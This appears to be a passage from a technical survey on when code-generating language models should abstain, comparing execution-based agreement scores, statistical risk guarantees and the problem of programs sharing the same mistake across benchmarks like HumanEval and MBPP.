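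Grouping compares the programs' outputs with each other, so the model doesn't need to know the right output for each test. This matters because models are bad at writing complete tests. Zhou and colleagues also tried treating the expected outputs as correct and estimating H@3 directly from them. For DeepSeek-Coder on the HumanEval benchmark, 39% of that method's refusals were justified, barely more than the 36% from refusing every task.

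Model-written inputs seem more useful. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (Dai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found that inputs from three models exercised 81% to 87% of the code in sampled programs, about as much as the benchmark's own tests.

Some of those inputs are invalid, however. Zhou and colleagues give the example of calculating the nth Fibonacci number, where n should not be negative. Three programs that are correct for valid inputs can still treat −1 differently: one raises an error, one returns 0, and one calls itself until Python stops it. Suppose six out of ten programs are correct, and two of them behave in each of these ways. The six correct programs then split into three groups of two, so if the other four share a mistake, they form the largest group.

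The filter first removes tests on which too many programs crash or fail. It then removes the remaining tests with the most varied outputs, up to a fixed share of the tests. The limit is necessary because a valid input can also produce varied outputs when the model is unsure how to solve the task. In the close-pairs example, the input 1, 5, 1.2 might be the only one that separates the two kinds of program. If the filter removed it, all ten programs would appear to agree.

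Dai and colleagues handle invalid inputs differently, by prompting the model to write programs that raise a particular error for them. They don't count it as a disagreement when one program rejects an input and another accepts it.

Zhou and colleagues give the usual formula for the entropy score and an approximation that averages −ln p over the groups without weighting them by size. If p is a group's share of the programs, the approximation can make a more lopsided split look less certain. It gives 0.92 for an 8–2 split and 0.69 for a 5–5 split, while the usual formula gives 0.50 and 0.69. Group size avoids this problem and is easier to interpret.

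### How well the refusals match the model's limits

Zhou and colleagues tested four open models on HumanEval and MBPP, the original versions of two benchmarks from the previous section. They used 60% of each benchmark to set the thresholds and the rest for testing. They sampled 256 programs per task and ran the oracle tests on them to establish which tasks each model should refuse. *Abstention precision* is the share of refused tasks that the model should have refused.

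The table compares a rule based on perplexity with one based on group size. The last column shows the approximate share of unsuitable tasks that the filtered version refused, derived from the published precision and F1 scores.

| Benchmark | Model | Precision, perplexity | Precision, group size | Precision, group size with filter | Unsuitable tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 36% | 61% | 72% | 68% |
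| HumanEval | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 22% | 44% | 73% | 43% |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 7B | 72% | 89% | 92% | 92% |
| HumanEval | WizardCoder 33B | 41% | 48% | 61% | 72% |
| MBPP | DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 37% | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| MBPP | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 39% | 40% | 49% | 46% |
| MBPP | CodeLlama 7B | 71% | 67% | 79% | 80% |
| MBPP | WizardCoder 33B | 38% | 63% | 69% | 58% |

Zhou and colleagues report average gains over the best existing method of 26.5 percentage points in precision and 11.9 in F1. These averages use whichever of the two scores, group size or entropy, did better in each case. A developer would have to choose one score in advance, but group size alone still gains about 25.6 points in precision and 10.1 in F1.

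Running the programs therefore gives a much better signal than perplexity, though the rule still makes many mistakes. Half of Qwen's refusals on MBPP were unnecessary, and it attempted more than half of the tasks it should have refused. Qwen's 73% precision on HumanEval is based on few cases, because the test set had about 66 tasks and only about a dozen were unsuitable for it.

In another comparison, both rules kept the average risk below 0.2 for Qwen on MBPP. This required refusing over 80% of the tasks with the perplexity rule and about 30% with the group-size rule. The result covers only one model on one benchmark, but it shows that a weak signal can leave many more tasks unanswered at the same risk limit.

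### What the guarantee covers

CodeRefuser sets its thresholds with a statistical method from *Learn then Test* (2021), which is related to the conformal methods described earlier. For each combination of thresholds, the method assumes that the risk is too high and keeps the combination only if the calibration tasks provide strong enough evidence against this. It also corrects for the number of combinations tried. The resulting guarantee is

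P( E[(1 − r(x)) × H@k(x)] ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ

where r(x) is 1 if the system refuses task x and 0 if it attempts it. E is the average over new tasks, and P is the probability over possible calibration sets. In the experiments, α was 0.2 and δ was 0.1. So for at least 90% of calibration sets, the average H@3 over new tasks is at most 0.2, counting refused tasks as zero.

The theorem limits only the risk, which *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explicitly defines as an average. It therefore doesn't support Zhou and colleagues' additional claim that H@k will be below α for any task the system attempts. If the system refuses 30 out of 100 tasks, it can attempt 20 hopeless ones and still meet the limit, provided it is certain to succeed on the other 50. If it refuses 80, it meets the limit even if the remaining 20 are all hopeless.

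A user probably cares more about the error rate among the tasks the system attempts. Jeong, Kim and Park (2025) control that rate instead in *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation*. They calibrate with *fuzzing*, in which software generates many inputs and records what a reference solution returns for each. At test time, their default signal is the average log-probability of the tokens. With the error limit set at 30%, GPT-4o's error rate on programming problems from the APPS benchmark fell from 43% to 22%, but it answered only 34% of the problems. In the main experiments, a program counted as correct if it passed about 65% of the generated tests. Requiring it to pass all of them gave a similar error rate of 23%.

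Like the conformal guarantees, both of these assume that the source of the tasks and the model stay the same after calibration. They also count a program as correct if it passes the calibration tests, and MBPP has only three oracle tests per task.

Zhou and colleagues set the thresholds on one benchmark, MBPP, and tested them on another, HumanEval. They found no significant decline overall. With group size and the filter, precision stayed at 92% for CodeLlama and rose from 61% to 72% for WizardCoder. It fell from 73% to 41% for Qwen, but that figure is unreliable because there were few refusals.

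### When the programs share a mistake

If nine of the ten close-pairs programs compared only neighbours, the largest group would contain 90% of the programs and be wrong. Disagreement is more informative, because when a task has one right output for each input, two programs that disagree can't both be right. If two sampled programs disagree on an input 40% of the time, a program must be wrong on it at least 20% of the time on average. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) uses disagreement to calculate a lower bound on error in this way, and reports that the method can detect two thirds of incorrect programs without false alarms.

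*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) derives how much agreement guarantees that an answer is correct. If the most common wrong answer never makes up more than 1/L of the wrong answers, then no wrong answer can make up more than 1/L of all answers, so any answer with a larger share must be right. If L is 3, a share above a third is enough. If all the errors are the same, L is 1 and no level of agreement proves an answer correct. In cases where the most common answer was wrong, the median estimate of L was between 1.33 and 1.50, depending on the model. These medians correspond to thresholds of 67% to 75%, but in about half of those cases the errors were more concentrated, which would require a higher threshold.

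Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, measured how often programs share mistakes. They had two small models each write six programs for each of a set of easy contest problems, then looked at the problems where at least three of the six were wrong. At least five of the six programs had the same wrong behaviour on 31% of these problems for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. When they combined three programs from each model, the figure was 6%.

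Mixing programs from different models also led to better decisions. Wei and colleagues set thresholds that accepted at most 5% of failing programs. With 12 programs from Qwen3-8B alone, the system accepted 40% of the passing ones. When half of the programs came from GLM4-9B, it accepted 72%.

But different models can still make the same mistake. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), the programs of four models behaved identically on 147 of HumanEval+'s 164 problems. The pass rate was 95% on these problems and 53% on the 17 where the models disagreed. Agreement was therefore a useful signal, but 7 of the 15 failures occurred when all four models agreed, so a rule that abstained only when they disagreed would have missed almost half of them.

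Sampling more programs from the same model doesn't help with shared mistakes, since it only measures the most common behaviour more precisely. Dai and colleagues found that the largest group of programs with the same behaviour was wrong in 52% of model-task combinations. In most of those cases, the model had written no correct program. Among the combinations where it had written at least one, a wrong group was larger than every correct group in 12%.

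One remedy for shared errors is to have the model also solve a related task that requires a different algorithm. If the original task is to convert seconds into hours, minutes and seconds, the related task could be to convert them back. The system then checks whether running one program after the other returns the original number. The second program is unlikely to contain a mistake that exactly cancels one in the first. Compared with requiring at least half the programs to agree, the method raised the accuracy of the answers given by about 7 percentage points on average. It could also select correct programs that the model wrote only 7% of the time. It still sometimes failed when both programs shared an error, often because the model had used its solution to the original task inside the reverse one.

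### How far apart the programs are

Strict grouping treats two programs that differ on one input the same as two that differ on every input. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) avoids this by scoring each program on its average agreement with the others, input by input. *ExeCRE* (2026) describes a case where the margin is small, with three correct programs, two with one bug and two with another. On each of the first two inputs, a different bug shows and the correct output has a majority. On the third, both bugs show and the four wrong programs agree. The correct programs score 13/21 and the wrong ones 11/21.

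*Distance-based uncertainty*, from He, Sharma and David (2026), in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, measures how much the groups differ. The distance between two groups is the share of inputs on which their outputs differ, with partial costs when both programs crash. One version of the score considers all pairs of groups:

SDE = Σ pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of the programs in groups i and j, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two groups. The other version, DSDE, is calculated for the program that the user will see. It sums pᵢ × dᵢ over all the other groups, where dᵢ is group i's distance from that program.

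He and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks on which ten programs split 8–2, so group size and entropy are the same for both. One task is to replace every digit of each number with the number's largest digit, so that 523 becomes 555, and add up the results. The two groups differed on one input in ten, a negative number that made the smaller group crash. The program shown to the user was correct and was in the larger group, so its DSDE was 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The other task is to simulate pouring water between a glass and a mug. The groups differed on every input, and all ten programs were wrong. The program shown was in the smaller group, so its DSDE was 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

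With ten programs and ten inputs per task, DSDE's AUC on LiveCodeBench was between 0.81 and 0.84 for four models, including Claude Opus 4.5. For GPT-4o-mini it was 0.84, compared with 0.61 for semantic entropy with a language model grouping the programs. However, an appendix lists an entropy score of 0.82 in the same setting, apparently calculated by grouping programs with the same outputs. If so, most of the improvement comes from running the programs, and measuring distance adds only about 0.02.

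The score also did well in Java and C++, but its AUC was only 0.67 on BigCodeBench's longer tasks. He and colleagues tested an abstention rule only for GPT-4o-mini on LiveCodeBench. They set the threshold to accept at most 5% of the wrong programs, but the rule accepted 6.4% on new tasks. The published accuracy implies that it also withheld almost half of the right programs. Unlike CodeRefuser, the rule has no statistical guarantee.

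### Looking for more information first

Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *When to Answer and When to Defer*, propose a framework that uses confidence to choose the next step. When confidence is low, the system tries again, and it abstains only if confidence stays low. If the request leaves out details, the system asks the model for an intermediate plan or generates a wider range of programs. If the program uses an unfamiliar library, the system adds documentation to the prompt or runs a compiler. If the task is too hard, the system divides it into smaller steps. The system doesn't ask the user in any of these cases, though the user may be the only one who knows what the request left out.

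Rathnasuriya and Yang tested only the confidence scores that would trigger the framework's planned further attempts, so there is no evidence yet on how many abstentions those attempts would turn into correct programs. A recalibration method that gives more weight to wrong programs lowered DeepSeek-Coder's Brier score on MBPP+ from 0.273 to 0.162. They also report over 70% accuracy when the system answered 80% of the tasks, but they don't name the model. If it was DeepSeek-Coder, which passed 66% of these tasks in the previous section, the gain would be modest. CodeLlama passed 46%, so even a perfect ranking could not have raised its accuracy above 58% at that coverage. Of the 16 confidence signals they compared, none worked for every kind of task.

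### Programs that do not fit, and the cost of running them

Comparing outputs works best for functions that always return the same result for the same input. A program that shuffles a playlist should give a different result each time, so the outputs would differ even if every version were correct. A web shop's behaviour depends on earlier clicks, stored data and other services, which a single input and output can't capture. Zhou and colleagues limit their method to tasks with deterministic solutions and tested it only in Python.

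Many ordinary requests have several right answers. Dai and colleagues give the example of a script that extracts customers from a file and could either sort them or leave them in their original order. The sampled programs would disagree, and the system might abstain even though any of them would satisfy the user. On 31 contest problems with several valid answers, their method's answers were on average 10 percentage points more accurate than the half-majority rule's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

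Running code that nobody has read can delete files, fill the memory or send data over the network. If the code installs a package that the model invented, it may also bring in malware. The developer needs an isolated environment with no access to real data and strict limits on time and memory. CodeRefuser runs up to 64 × 64 = 4,096 combinations of program and test for each task, so a bad program has many chances to do damage. Isolation makes it harder to test programs that are meant to change files or contact other services.

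Sampling more programs also takes more computation. Generating 64 programs takes roughly 64 times as much as generating one, before counting the tests. Far fewer may be enough. With three programs and three inputs, DSDE kept an AUC of 0.78 and took about two seconds per task. Dai and colleagues' reverse tasks use 4.9 times as many tokens as choosing the largest group. Wei and colleagues save computation by starting with small models and turning to a large one only when the small models' programs disagree or fail the example tests. With a large Qwen model, this reduced computation by about 65% and lowered the pass rate from 87.7% to 86.1%.

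### Self-knowledge or testing?

In CodeRefuser, the model writes programs and tests, and separate software runs them, compares the outputs and decides whether to abstain. This does not require the model to have any knowledge of itself. Anyone who can send the model requests could run the same procedure, so the result is not introspection under the definitions discussed earlier.

The rule measures whether one model solves a task consistently, and in that sense it estimates the model's knowledge boundary, much as repeated answers to a trivia question do. But Wei and colleagues got better decisions by replacing half of a model's programs with another model's. That would make little sense if the aim were to find out what the first model knows, but evidence from a second model is just as useful to someone who needs a working program.

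A coding agent could also run this procedure by writing several programs and comparing their results before it replies. Disagreement would give it a good reason to say "I don't know", but that reason would come from test results rather than self-knowledge. A developer could then train the model to predict those results from the request alone, as Anthropic did with P(IK). However, if the training labels came from agreement between programs instead of oracle tests, the model would learn to be confident about tasks on which it always makes the same mistake.
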